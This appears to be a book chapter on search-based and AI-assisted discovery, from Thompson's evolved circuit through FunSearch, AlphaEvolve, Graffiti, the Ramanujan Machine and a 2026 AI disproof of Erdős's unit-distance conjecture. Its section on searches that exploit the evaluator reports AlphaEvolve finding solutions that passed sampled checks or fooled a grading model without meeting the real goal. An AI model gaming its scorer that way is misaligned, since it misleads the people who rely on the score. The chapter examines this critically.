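Variation and selection can find solutions that people don't know how to build, as long as they can recognise when one solution is better than another. In the 1990s, this method produced an electronic circuit that the designer of the search could not explain. More recent versions, in which a language model makes the changes, have improved on results that mathematicians had been unable to beat for decades.

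### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes running the loop of variation and selection on a real chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a user can rewire by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson used 100 of its 4,096 cells. A string of 1,800 bits determined what each of these cells did and how it was connected to its neighbours.

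The circuit had to tell two tones apart, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, so the circuit had to measure periods roughly 100,000 times longer. Many people thought this would be impossible.

Thompson began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored the string by how much the chip's average output differed between the two pitches. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The computer made the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two together, and changed about three bits at random in each new string.

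The best circuit in the first generation put out 5 volts for every input and scored above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best one was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 650 it was starting to respond differently to the tones, and by about generation 4,100 it made no visible mistakes. The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else. It tested at most 250,000 of the 2^1800 possible circuits, a number with 542 digits.

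To find out which cells mattered, Thompson froze their outputs at constant values and kept each freeze that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse. One was essential even though its own output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had designed the cells for digital logic, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components, in ways that a digital designer has to avoid.

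The circuit worked perfectly over the ten-degree temperature range that had occurred during the run, but outside that range its output began to flicker. When Thompson loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on another chip of the same type. Its performance therefore depended on the temperature and the hardware, but it is an exaggeration to say that it only worked on one chip.

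Engineers later explained much of the circuit, but not all of it. They found that it is inactive while the input is high. Within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, it gives the right output for the length of the pulse that has just ended. They explained how most of the circuit turns a slight difference in oscillation into a steady output. They also found that the unconnected cells lie along the paths of delicate signals and adjust the signals' timing. They could not find where the chip stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was a slow build-up of charge somewhere in the silicon. Neither a simulation nor a copy of the circuit built from separate parts reproduced the effect.

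### FunSearch and cap sets

Random changes to a string of bits are usually harmful, and random changes to a computer program are even more likely to break it. A language model can change a program so that it still runs. In December 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch, which uses a language model to write short programs and an evaluator to score them, then gives some of the best back to the model as input for writing more.

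Its best-known result concerns cap sets. Take all the points whose n coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of points that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large it can be. In two dimensions the answer is 4 of the 9 points, for example (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). In four dimensions it is 20 of the 81 points. (Players of the card game Set will recognise this as the largest number of cards that can lie on the table without a set.)

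Taking every point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 always gives a set with no three points on a line, and in eight dimensions that set has 2^8 = 256 points. The largest previously known set in eight dimensions had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. Anyone can verify this without trusting FunSearch. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a checker goes through the 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third point is never in the set.

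People wrote a procedure that goes through the points in some order and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The model wrote only the function that decides the order. Any order gives a valid cap set, so the evaluator only has to count its points.

Mathematicians would have learned little from a list of 512 points, but they can learn from reading a program. In Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues' *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the most useful discovery of this kind came from a program for a related 12-dimensional construction, which mathematicians use as a building block for large cap sets in higher dimensions. The program treated the coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the coordinates within a group left the construction unchanged. The researchers then searched only for constructions with this symmetry, which let them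 handle 24 dimensions and show that the largest cap sets eventually grow at least as fast as about 2.220^n, a new record. The model had produced the pattern, but people recognised it and used it elsewhere, which is one of the abilities that understanding requires.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

FunSearch evolved functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves programs of several hundred lines and needs only thousands. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program. Google's Gemini models then suggest edits, and the system stores the edited programs with their scores to build on later.

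Its most famous result is a way to multiply matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen did it with seven. The top right entry of the answer, for example, should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, and Strassen gets it by adding two products:

a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

This helps reduce the total number of multiplications because both products are also used for other entries. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2×2 matrices, so using the trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a general method with fewer. Researchers had reached 47 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Other schemes also used fewer than 49, but they could not be applied to matrices of matrices, which is necessary for such a method to be useful for large matrices.

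AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications by evolving a program that searches for such methods. Novikov and colleagues gave it a standard program that starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve changed that program in 15 steps, adding, for example, random noise and a penalty for numbers that were not close to whole or half numbers, which people had asked for in the prompt. The improved program then found the method. The evaluator rounded each number to the nearest whole or half number, so the result is exact and anyone can check it by algebra.

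AlphaEvolve's method used complex numbers, which contain i, the square root of −1. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) pointed out that a change of coordinates can fill even Strassen's method with i's that it doesn't need. They then found one that removes the i's from AlphaEvolve's method, leaving only fractions. Their version works in any number system where one can divide by 2. They also worked out many of the method's symmetries, but wrote that the origins of such symmetries "remain unclear". They mention that someone had already announced a similar result.

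The reduction from 49 to 48 multiplications is small. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using the method at six levels takes about 12% fewer multiplications, and extra additions can easily cancel that out. The first version with fractions needed 315 additions and other simple operations for each 4×4 product. In March, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presented a variant with smaller rounding errors. On 5 October, Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, reduced the 315 operations to 204, compared with 156 for the best version with 49 multiplications. They did this partly by reasoning about which forms of the method could need few operations, and partly with their own search programs.

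People have made the method simpler, more general and more practical. They can show that it works and relate it to other versions, but they still have no short explanation of why 48 multiplications are enough. Nobody knows the smallest possible number of multiplications even for 3×3 matrices.

### Sixty-seven problems

Terence Tao and three colleagues tested AlphaEvolve much more widely, on 67 problems, in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). The system rediscovered the best known solution to most of them, found a better one for several, and did worse than people had on others.

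They used it in two ways. In *search mode*, it evolves programs that look for a good object within a time limit, as in the matrix case. These programs are often unreadable, but people can study the objects they find. In *generalizer mode*, it evolves one program that has to work for many sizes of the same problem, in the hope of finding a formula.

One success in generalizer mode was about Kakeya sets. In a grid where arithmetic wraps around at a prime p, a Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

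p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points. A second AI system, Deep Think, proved the formula, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into Lean. In four dimensions Deep Think's proof revealed a connection with elliptic curves, which explained the odd size of one of the error terms. That proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. They also found that the four-dimensional construction was close to one already in the literature, which they had not given to AlphaEvolve.

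AlphaEvolve built a related kind of set, named after Otto Nikodym, from complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and improved on both AlphaEvolve's result and the previous record.

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach if someone had spent the time to find the right combination of existing ideas. They did not think it was the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. They also found that experts in a problem always got better results from it than other users.

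By 2026 researchers outside Google had similar tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Engineers have also applied the approach to practical problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), for example, uses it to try to speed up calculations on encrypted data. Setting up the search can still be the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours per problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes scientists who spent many months discovering unstated constraints and finding a scoring method that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

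### Searches that exploit the evaluator

Scoring is difficult because the loop keeps anything that scores well, whether or not it does what people wanted. Thompson's search got stuck on circuits that connected the input to the output, because tiny measurement effects gave them a score. He fixed this by adjusting the formula so that they scored zero. He had also tried an evaluator that only recorded whether the output was above or below a threshold, but it failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

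Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. For example, when the goal is a function that is never negative, the evaluator can test many points but not all of them, so the search may find a function that dips below zero between the tested points. In other experiments, the evaluator relied on answers from a cheap language model, and the search found solutions that scored well because of that model's mistakes.

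The temperature problem in Thompson's circuit has the same cause. Every test took place on one corner of one chip within a ten-degree range, so a circuit that depended on those conditions scored as well as one that did not. To fix this, Thompson proposed evaluating circuits on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

Exploiting a loophole doesn't show that a system has failed to understand the problem, since a tax lawyer who finds a loophole may understand the law very well. These cases do show that a system can reach a high score without solving the intended problem. The loop uses an understanding of what the solution is for only if somebody has put that understanding into the evaluator or the prompt.

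How much it matters whether anyone understands a solution depends on the evaluator. The tests for cap sets and matrix multiplication are exact, so people can rely on those results without knowing how they arose. Thompson's evaluator only sampled the circuit's behaviour, so even a partial understanding was useful. The engineers who studied the circuit showed that it resets completely every time the input goes high. It is therefore very unlikely to drift into a strange failure after months of use, which no short test could have established.

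### How blind the variation is

The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought works by "blind variation and selective retention". He held that gaining new knowledge requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to keep the selected ones. He called variations "blind" when they are produced without knowledge of which will succeed, even if they aren't random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind in this sense, and so is an exhaustive search.

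Thompson's mutations fit this description exactly, but AlphaEvolve's edits fit it less well. Georgiev and colleagues stress that these edits are "not random character flips" and draw on earlier programs and expert advice. The program that found the 48 multiplications is even further from Campbell's idea, because it used the direction of each error to choose its next step, which Campbell explicitly excluded.

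Dean Keith Simonton, another psychologist, treated blindness as a matter of degree. He gave each idea three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability p that a person comes up with it at the start, its usefulness u, and the extent v to which the person already knows how useful it is. The idea's "sightedness" is p × u × v. If all three are 1, the person goes straight to a solution she knows will work and doesn't need to test it. If v is 0, she has to test the idea to find out whether it is useful, even if it is brilliant.

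This version suits language models better, and the experiments suggest roughly how blind their proposals are. On one problem that Georgiev and colleagues studied, a cheap model needed about twice as many attempts as an expensive one. A better model should not have helped if the proposals were completely blind. In another experiment, AlphaEvolve failed to find a good Nikodym set until the researchers told it what size was possible, though not how to reach it. It then improved immediately. But the proposals were far from fully sighted, since the system still needed thousands of them and an evaluator to choose among them. Adding some proposals from a weaker model sometimes helped, apparently because they added variety.

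Campbell responded to the objection that thinkers often seem to know where to look by arguing that such shortcuts rest on knowledge gained through earlier trial and error. One could say the same of a language model, which learned from texts by people who had already made many of the mistakes. His answer is probably partly right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any sign of foresight can be attributed to blind trials in the past. It also doesn't show that a search using this knowledge is blind now, even if all knowledge began with blind trials.

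The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a more general lesson from evolution, which he called "competence without comprehension". Natural selection produced wings without understanding flight, and a computer can add without knowing what a number is. Thompson's circuit is about as clear an example as one could ask for, since neither the random changes nor the scoring contained any idea of how to measure time. With AlphaEvolve, people's comprehension enters through the evaluator, the advice and the texts that the model learned from. (Whether the model has any of its own is a separate question, for a later section.)

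Dennett also thought that evolved things can have reasons that nobody has ever had in mind. The unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit were there because they adjusted the timing of nearby signals, and they had been doing so since the end of the run, well before an engineer worked it out.

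## Machine-generated conjectures and who understands them

The cap sets and matrix methods that language models helped to find are finite objects, so anyone can check them completely. A conjecture usually covers infinitely many cases, and a program can test only some of them. If it finds a pattern that holds in every case it tests, the result may be a plausible statement that nobody can prove. Balmer did something similar by hand with four wavelengths. Programs can do it thousands of times a day, so people also need a way to choose which patterns to study.

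### Graffiti and its filter

In the mid-1980s the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that proposes inequalities between invariants of graphs. A graph consists of vertices joined by edges, and an invariant is a number that doesn't depend on how the graph is drawn. Examples are the number of vertices, n, and the smallest and largest degrees, δ and Δ. The independence number, α, is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The matching number, μ, is the largest number of edges that share no endpoints.

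A program that generates conjectures can easily print too many. Hao Wang wrote one for logic in the late 1950s, and *The Optimist* (Davila, 2024) quotes his admission that he had "not even attempted to analyze the mass of data obtained". Fajtlowicz filtered the output with the Dalmatian heuristic, which keeps an inequality only if it holds for every graph in the database and gives a tighter bound than all the earlier inequalities for at least one graph.

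*Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) lists the invariants of nine small graphs, and four of them are enough to show how the filter works.

| Graph | α | n − μ | n − δ | Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Two joined vertices, each with two more attached | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Suppose the program has already accepted α ≤ n − μ. It then accepts α ≤ n − δ, because this is tighter for the triangle. It rejects α ≤ Δ², which is true of all nine graphs but never the tightest bound. That inequality is also false in general, since a path of nine vertices has α = 5 and Δ² = 4.

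The two remaining inequalities are easy to prove. The first holds because each edge of a matching contains at most one vertex of an independent set, so at least μ vertices are outside the set. Many of Graffiti's conjectures were much harder. In 1988 Fan Chung proved one of the best known, that the average distance between two vertices of a connected graph is at most α. Others led to papers in graph theory and mathematical chemistry.

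### TxGraffiti

Davila has developed a successor, TxGraffiti, since 2016. It fits a straight line instead of trying out formulas. Given a target such as α and another invariant x, it looks for the line mx + b that is at or above α for every graph in its table, with the smallest total gap. It can also restrict the search to graphs with some property, such as regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree. Four of the nine graphs are regular, with (μ, α) equal to (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 1) and (4, 4). The closest line for these four gives α ≤ μ, with equality for three of them.

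TxGraffiti found this bound for regular graphs in general, and it has a short proof. In a graph where every vertex has r edges, with r at least 1, any k vertices in an independent set have kr edges in total, all leading to vertices outside the set. Each outside vertex has only r edges, so the kr edges must reach at least k outside vertices. By a theorem that Philip Hall proved in 1935, this is enough to pair every vertex in the set with a different neighbour. The pairs form a matching, so μ is at least α.

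The proof also works for any graph in which the vertices outside the set have no more edges than the vertices inside it. The star fails this condition because its centre has three edges and each arm has one. The program found that the inequality held for the regular graphs in its table, but produced no explanation of why regularity mattered.

An earlier successor, Graffiti.pc, could handle millions of graphs, but Davila reports that its conjectures were not always better, because the data lacked certain small, special graphs that could have served as counterexamples. TxGraffiti uses a table of only a few hundred graphs, which he has collected over several years from extreme cases and known counterexamples. Much of what mathematicians know about graphs therefore reaches the program through the choice of graphs in the table.

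### The Ramanujan Machine

*The Ramanujan Machine* (2019) describes how a group at the Technion in Israel searched for formulas for constants such as π and e. The formulas are continued fractions, which are fractions within fractions that go on forever. One program calculates many continued fractions and many simple expressions containing a constant, each to a few digits, and looks for values that appear in both lists. It then recalculates the matches to many more digits. A second program adjusts the numbers in a continued fraction step by step to reduce the error.

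One of the results is

e/(e − 2) = 4 − 1/(5 − 2/(6 − 3/(7 − …)))

The left side is about 3.784422. Cutting the fraction off after one, two, three, four and five levels gives 4, 3.8, 3.785714, 3.784530 and 3.784431, so the two sides appear to agree.

How many digits would be convincing? If wrong candidates have effectively random digits, a search through N candidates should produce about N × 10^(−d) accidental matches to d digits. For a billion candidates, five digits would give about 10,000 false matches, so agreement to five digits is nearly worthless. Fifty digits would give 10^(−41), which makes an accident very hard to believe. (N has to count every comparison. If the program compares two lists, that is the length of one times the length of the other.)

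This is strong evidence, but not a proof. The estimate assumes that wrong candidates behave randomly, and some near misses have a mathematical cause. The number e^(π√163), for example, is

262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

The number e^(π√163) differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth. Number theorists can explain why it is so close and show that it isn't whole. Checking more digits can show that a conjectured formula is false, but no finite number of matching digits can prove it.

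### Why the fraction gives e

Cutting the fraction off at successive levels gives 4/1, 19/5, 106/28, 685/181 and so on. The numerators and denominators follow the same rule, in which each new term is (n + 4) times the previous term minus n times the term before that. For example, when n = 2, the numerator is 6 × 19 − 2 × 4 = 106.

A standard method turns such a rule into a differential equation. Solving it here shows that the numerators, divided by 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on, are the coefficients of x, x², x³, x⁴ and so on in the power series for e^x/(1 − x)³. It also shows that each denominator divided by its numerator gets closer and closer to

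∫₀¹ (1 − s)² e^(−s) ds = 1 − 2/e

The reciprocal of this is e/(e − 2). The calculation also gives the values of fractions that start with a different number, which the numerical match doesn't provide. Starting at 3, with 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − …)), changes the power of (1 − s) from 2 to 1 and gives e. Starting at 5 changes the power to 3 and gives e/(6 − 2e).

Lynch (2021), in *Derangements and Continued Fractions for e*, found a more concrete explanation for another of the project's formulas, a continued fraction for e. If six students put their phones in a box and each takes one out at random, there are 720 possible outcomes, and in 265 of them nobody gets their own phone. The ratio 720/265 is about 2.717, and the same ratio for larger groups approaches e as the number of students grows. Lynch derived the continued fraction from these ratios.

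### Known, proved and unexplained formulas

Some mathematicians thought the project claimed too much. According to a comment on *Some well-known results* (Rohan), a page on the project's website, Frank Calegari wrote that nothing the project had found would have surprised Gauss. In the *Peer Review File* (2021) for the version published in *Nature*, one referee complained that many results labelled new were special cases of a continued fraction Gauss already knew. The group answered that the origin of other formulas was still unknown, and added formulas that calculated Catalan's constant (1 − 1/9 + 1/25 − 1/49 + …, about 0.916) more efficiently than the previous record. Another referee called even the unproved conjectures "virtually certain".

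It can be hard to tell whether a formula is new. The Ramanujan Machine website lists one that two contributors submitted in March 2021. A month later, the group found an equivalent result in the appendix of a textbook.

Other people have since proved many of the conjectures. In *A Note on the Ramanujan Machine*, Brier, Naccache and Yifrach-Stav (2022) derived many of them, though not all, from a single algebraic observation. In *Proof and generalization of conjectures of Ramanujan Machine*, Yamamoto (2024), then at a Tokyo high school, proved 38, of which 31 were special cases of one general formula. Much of what had looked like separate discoveries therefore turned out to be different forms of a few facts.

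The group also looked for a theory behind its list. *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023) introduced the conservative matrix field, a grid in which each step from one point to the next has a matrix attached. Multiplying the matrices along a walk through the grid gives a product that depends only on where the walk starts and ends. Walking forever in a fixed direction gives a formula for a constant, and different directions give different formulas. The group says it got the idea entirely from studying the many formulas its algorithm had produced.

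Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, then used language models to collect formulas for π from 455,050 papers. They confirmed 385 formulas numerically and proved relations between 360 of them. A single matrix field generates 166. For example, they proved that these two series are equivalent:

π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

π − 3 = 1/6 − 1/30 + 1/84 − 1/180 + …

This partly answers the referee's complaint. Mathematicians learned little from most of the individual formulas, but together the formulas led people to a structure that explains why so many exist.

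### A conjecture about knots that failed

In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby on knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians can describe a knot by its signature, a whole number they calculate from a drawing of it. They can also describe most knots by the natural geometry of the surrounding space, which has measurements such as volume. Nobody knew of a clear connection between the two descriptions.

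The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements. It succeeded often enough to suggest that some connection existed. They then measured how much each input affected the prediction. A few stood out, all describing the shape of a tube around the knot. The mathematicians combined these into one new number, the natural slope, and saw that it was close to twice the signature. Their first conjecture was that the difference was never more than

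c₁ × volume + c₂

for some constants c₁ and c₂. It held in several large datasets, but then the team constructed counterexamples from a special type of braid. They repaired the statement by bringing in another measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space contains a very short loop. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021) proves that the difference is at most a constant times

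volume / (injectivity radius)³

Mathematicians used the network to identify which measurements to examine. They defined the slope themselves, stated the conjecture, worked out which knots would violate it and proved a corrected version. The new bound is weaker for knots whose surrounding space contains very short loops.

### Murmurations

The discovery of murmurations also began with a prediction that worked better than people expected. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − x. For each prime p, number theorists count the equation's solutions among the remainders 0 to p − 1 and subtract the count from p to get a number a_p. For p = 5 this equation has seven solutions, so a₅ = −2. The curve's rank measures how plentiful its solutions in fractions are, with finitely many if the rank is 0 and infinitely many otherwise.

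*Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* (2026) recounts that machine learning had predicted the rank of an elliptic curve surprisingly well from a finite list of its numbers a_p. This led Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee, Thomas Oliver and Alexey Pozdnyakov to ask how rank affects a_p. They averaged a_p over many curves of the same rank and plotted the averages against p. The averages rose and fell in waves, which they called murmurations, after the patterns made by flocks of starlings.

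In *Variations on murmurations*, Martin (2025) says that Andrew Sutherland then used computations to make the patterns clearer and find them in other families of objects. Nina Zubrilina proved that they occur for a large class of modular forms, which are functions closely related to elliptic curves. *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* (2025) explains that the proofs came first for modular forms because mathematicians have trace formulas for calculating the necessary averages in that case.

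The elliptic curves themselves are harder to explain. Alex Cowan's *Murmurations and ratios conjectures* (2024) calls their case "mysterious" and says that nobody had even a rough theoretical prediction for the original experiments. Cowan obtained a result for curves ordered differently, by the size of their coefficients, but it depends on other unproved conjectures. In November 2026, *Murmurations in Short Intervals for Elliptic Curves Ordered by Height* still reported no proof of an explicit formula for the waves. Mathematicians understand why related objects behave like this and have a good idea of what to prove for elliptic curves, but the original pattern is still partly an observation.

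### Success rates and interest

Newer systems search more widely. The system in *The Optimist* combines several graph invariants at once and often produces hundreds of candidate conjectures for a single target. *The Ramanujan Library* (Beit-Halachmi and Kaminer, 2025) presents a system that looks for relations between different constants. A success rate alone would mean little for such systems, because a program can score 100% by printing only trivial truths.

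It is easier to measure how often AI systems settle existing conjectures. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave GPT models a sample of 200. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these 125 answers passed review by a language model. But some of the counterexamples, though correct, were of little mathematical interest because they only took advantage of a condition that the conjecture's author had forgotten to state. *OEIS Open* (2026), a test that includes 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, also compares success with how often people cite each sequence, which is a rough measure of interest.

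Fajtlowicz's filter suggests that choosing an interesting conjecture doesn't always require understanding. A program can apply the filter without any idea of what a graph is for, and mathematicians found many of the resulting conjectures worth proving. But the filter only tests whether a statement adds something to a particular table and a particular list of earlier statements. Fajtlowicz and Davila chose the invariants, the graphs and the form of the inequalities. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (2024) adds that people have to keep the program's list of known results up to date, or it will keep proposing results that are already known.

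The filter does not test whether a formula is interesting, which depends on what else is known. Someone who understands a general formula, like the referee who recognised Gauss's fraction, can see at once that a special case adds nothing. Lynch similarly writes that a conjecture generator gives "very limited insight" into the significance of its results. Judging significance requires seeing how a statement would connect with other work, which is close to being able to use an idea elsewhere. A program that only compares numbers has none of that ability, though a system trained on the mathematical literature might acquire some.

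The physicist Roger Penrose argued that computers can't understand mathematics. Fajtlowicz intended Graffiti partly as a test of a related question, whether machines can discover mathematics. Davila thinks Graffiti's record supports the view that experiments can settle that question. The record shows that a program can propose good conjectures, but Penrose could accept this and still say that the understanding came from the people who chose its invariants and proved its conjectures. Davila also found that experts often had little use for TxGraffiti's more complicated inequalities, even when they gave tighter bounds, because they were harder to interpret and less likely to suggest a proof.

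## Two AI proofs of 2026: unit distances and forced Navier–Stokes blow-up

Graffiti and its successors proposed statements and left people to prove them. In 2026, models at OpenAI produced complete proofs of two much harder statements. Specialists had already shortened the first proof, about distances between points, to a few pages by the day OpenAI announced it. The second, about the motion of fluids, was 166 pages long, and two weeks after its release mathematicians said they had learned very little from it.

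### Erdős's question

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be distance 1 apart. Points spaced 1 apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four nearest neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős did better by using a longer distance within the grid. A step of a squares across and b squares up has length √(a² + b²), so he looked for numbers that are sums of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Allowing for direction and order, that makes 16 different steps of length √65. If the whole grid is shrunk by a factor of √65, these steps have length 1, most points have 16 neighbours at that distance, and there are about 8n pairs. The number 1,105, which is 5 × 13 × 17, gives 32 steps. Each extra prime that leaves remainder 1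 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps, but it also makes them longer, so the grid has to be larger to contain them. With the best balance, the number of pairs is about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected that for any fixed exponent c above 1, even 1.0001, every large enough set of n points has fewer than n^c such pairs, and he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best proven upper limit, n^(4/3), dates from 1984. On 16 April 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom put the question on a list of the top ten Erdős problems, partly to show that not all Erdős problems were easy ones that nobody had tried. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture.

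### Points from a lattice in many dimensions

The proof generalises Erdős's grid. Its points are the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi from the first section. Since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and the two factors have the same size, dividing one by the other gives a number of size 1:

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

This is the familiar 3-4-5 triangle. In a grid with spacing 1/5, a step of 3/5 across and 4/5 up has length exactly 1.

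The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the whole numbers of larger number fields. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions of equations, such as √5 or i. √5 and −√5 are algebraically indistinguishable, so 1 + √5 can equally be read as 1 − √5. In the fields that the proof uses, each number has f different readings as a complex number, counting a reading and its mirror image as one. These readings are the coordinates of a point in f complex dimensions, where the field's whole numbers form a regular lattice. In these fields, a number of size 1 in one reading also has size 1 in all the others.

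Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a short version of the argument:

1. Take such a lattice, scaled to make it finer, and keep the points inside a region of fixed radius.
2. Find many lattice points whose coordinates all have size 1. Adding one of these to a point in the region gives another lattice point. The new point is sure to be in the region too if every coordinate of the old one was at least 1 away from the edge. The share of points that meet this condition shrinks as f grows, so there must be enough numbers of size 1 to make up for it.
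3. Keep only one coordinate of each point. This is a single complex number, so it marks a place in the plane. No two points land in the same place, and each step from part 2 now has length exactly 1.

Suppose there are at most A^f points, and each has on average at least B^f others at distance 1. If A and B stay the same as f grows, and B is greater than 1, then B^f is at least n^(log B/log A), where n is the number of points. The number of pairs is therefore at least half of

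n^(1 + log B/log A)

and the exponent is fixed and greater than 1. Erdős kept f = 1 and used more and more primes in larger and larger grids. The new proof keeps the primes and the radius fixed and lets f grow.

Keeping A and B constant is hard, because in most sequences of fields the lattice gets sparser as f grows. Finding numbers of size 1 is also hard. A prime that splits fully in the field gives f pairs of factors, and choosing up to k copies from each pair gives (k + 1)^f combinations. But these factors are ideals, which stand in for numbers in fields where ordinary factorisation fails, and a combination of ideals need not correspond to an actual number. The ideals fall into h classes, and any two in the same class differ by a factor that is an actual number. Some class contains at least (k + 1)^f/h of the combinations, and comparing them gives that many numbers of size 1. If h grows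 no faster than some fixed number to the power f, a large enough k makes B greater than 1, even after allowing for the steps that leave the region.

Number theorists already had fields with the right properties. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, in which the lattices do not become too sparse and h does not grow too fast. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had shown that chosen primes can split completely in every field of such a tower. Alon and colleagues' example uses the prime 101 and gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, which disproves the conjecture because any fixed exponent above 1 is enough. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, improved every step and raised the exponent to 1.014.

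### How quickly people understood it

According to Sawin, Lijie Chen at OpenAI ran the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. They then asked outside experts. Daniel Litt, who knew the theory of towers, wrote that he was soon convinced, and he spent the following weekend thinking about improvements. Alon and eight colleagues had their own version of the proof ready by the day of the announcement. A reader with one or two graduate courses in algebraic number theory can follow it.

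They also simplified the argument. The model had used each of many primes once, so the number of primes had to be balanced carefully against the sparseness of the lattice. Sawin saw that high powers of a single prime were enough. Victor Wang suggested a simpler kind of tower, and nobody is sure why the model had not used it.

Sawin could also explain why the method doesn't work for the related problem of finding how few different distances n points can have. Each time a prime contributes a pair of factors in the unit distance problem, it at least doubles the number of choices. In the related problem, a prime of size 101 would help by only about 1%, too little to make up for the sparser lattices that come with adding primes. Within weeks, these mathematicians understood the solution well by the first section's working definition, since they could explain it, change its parts and say what happens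 when someone tries it on other problems.

### Why people had missed it

Bloom thinks a person would have been unlikely to make the discovery, because a good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, keep exploring other number fields, and know enough about towers to complete the proof. Sawin adds that the obvious experiment, replacing the Gaussian integers with another fixed field and taking larger and larger grids, is discouraging because it gives Erdős's estimate again for every field, with no hint that larger fields would help.

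Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number fields, but only fields of limited degree, meaning those with a limited number of readings. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can pursue such approaches for longer. Arul Shankar read the model's recorded reasoning and found that most of it was an attempt to build a counterexample. The model moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

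The mathematician Timothy Gowers misheard the news and thought the model had *proved* the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians would soon be obsolete, and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. A proof would have seemed to need a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He did not claim that this had happened.

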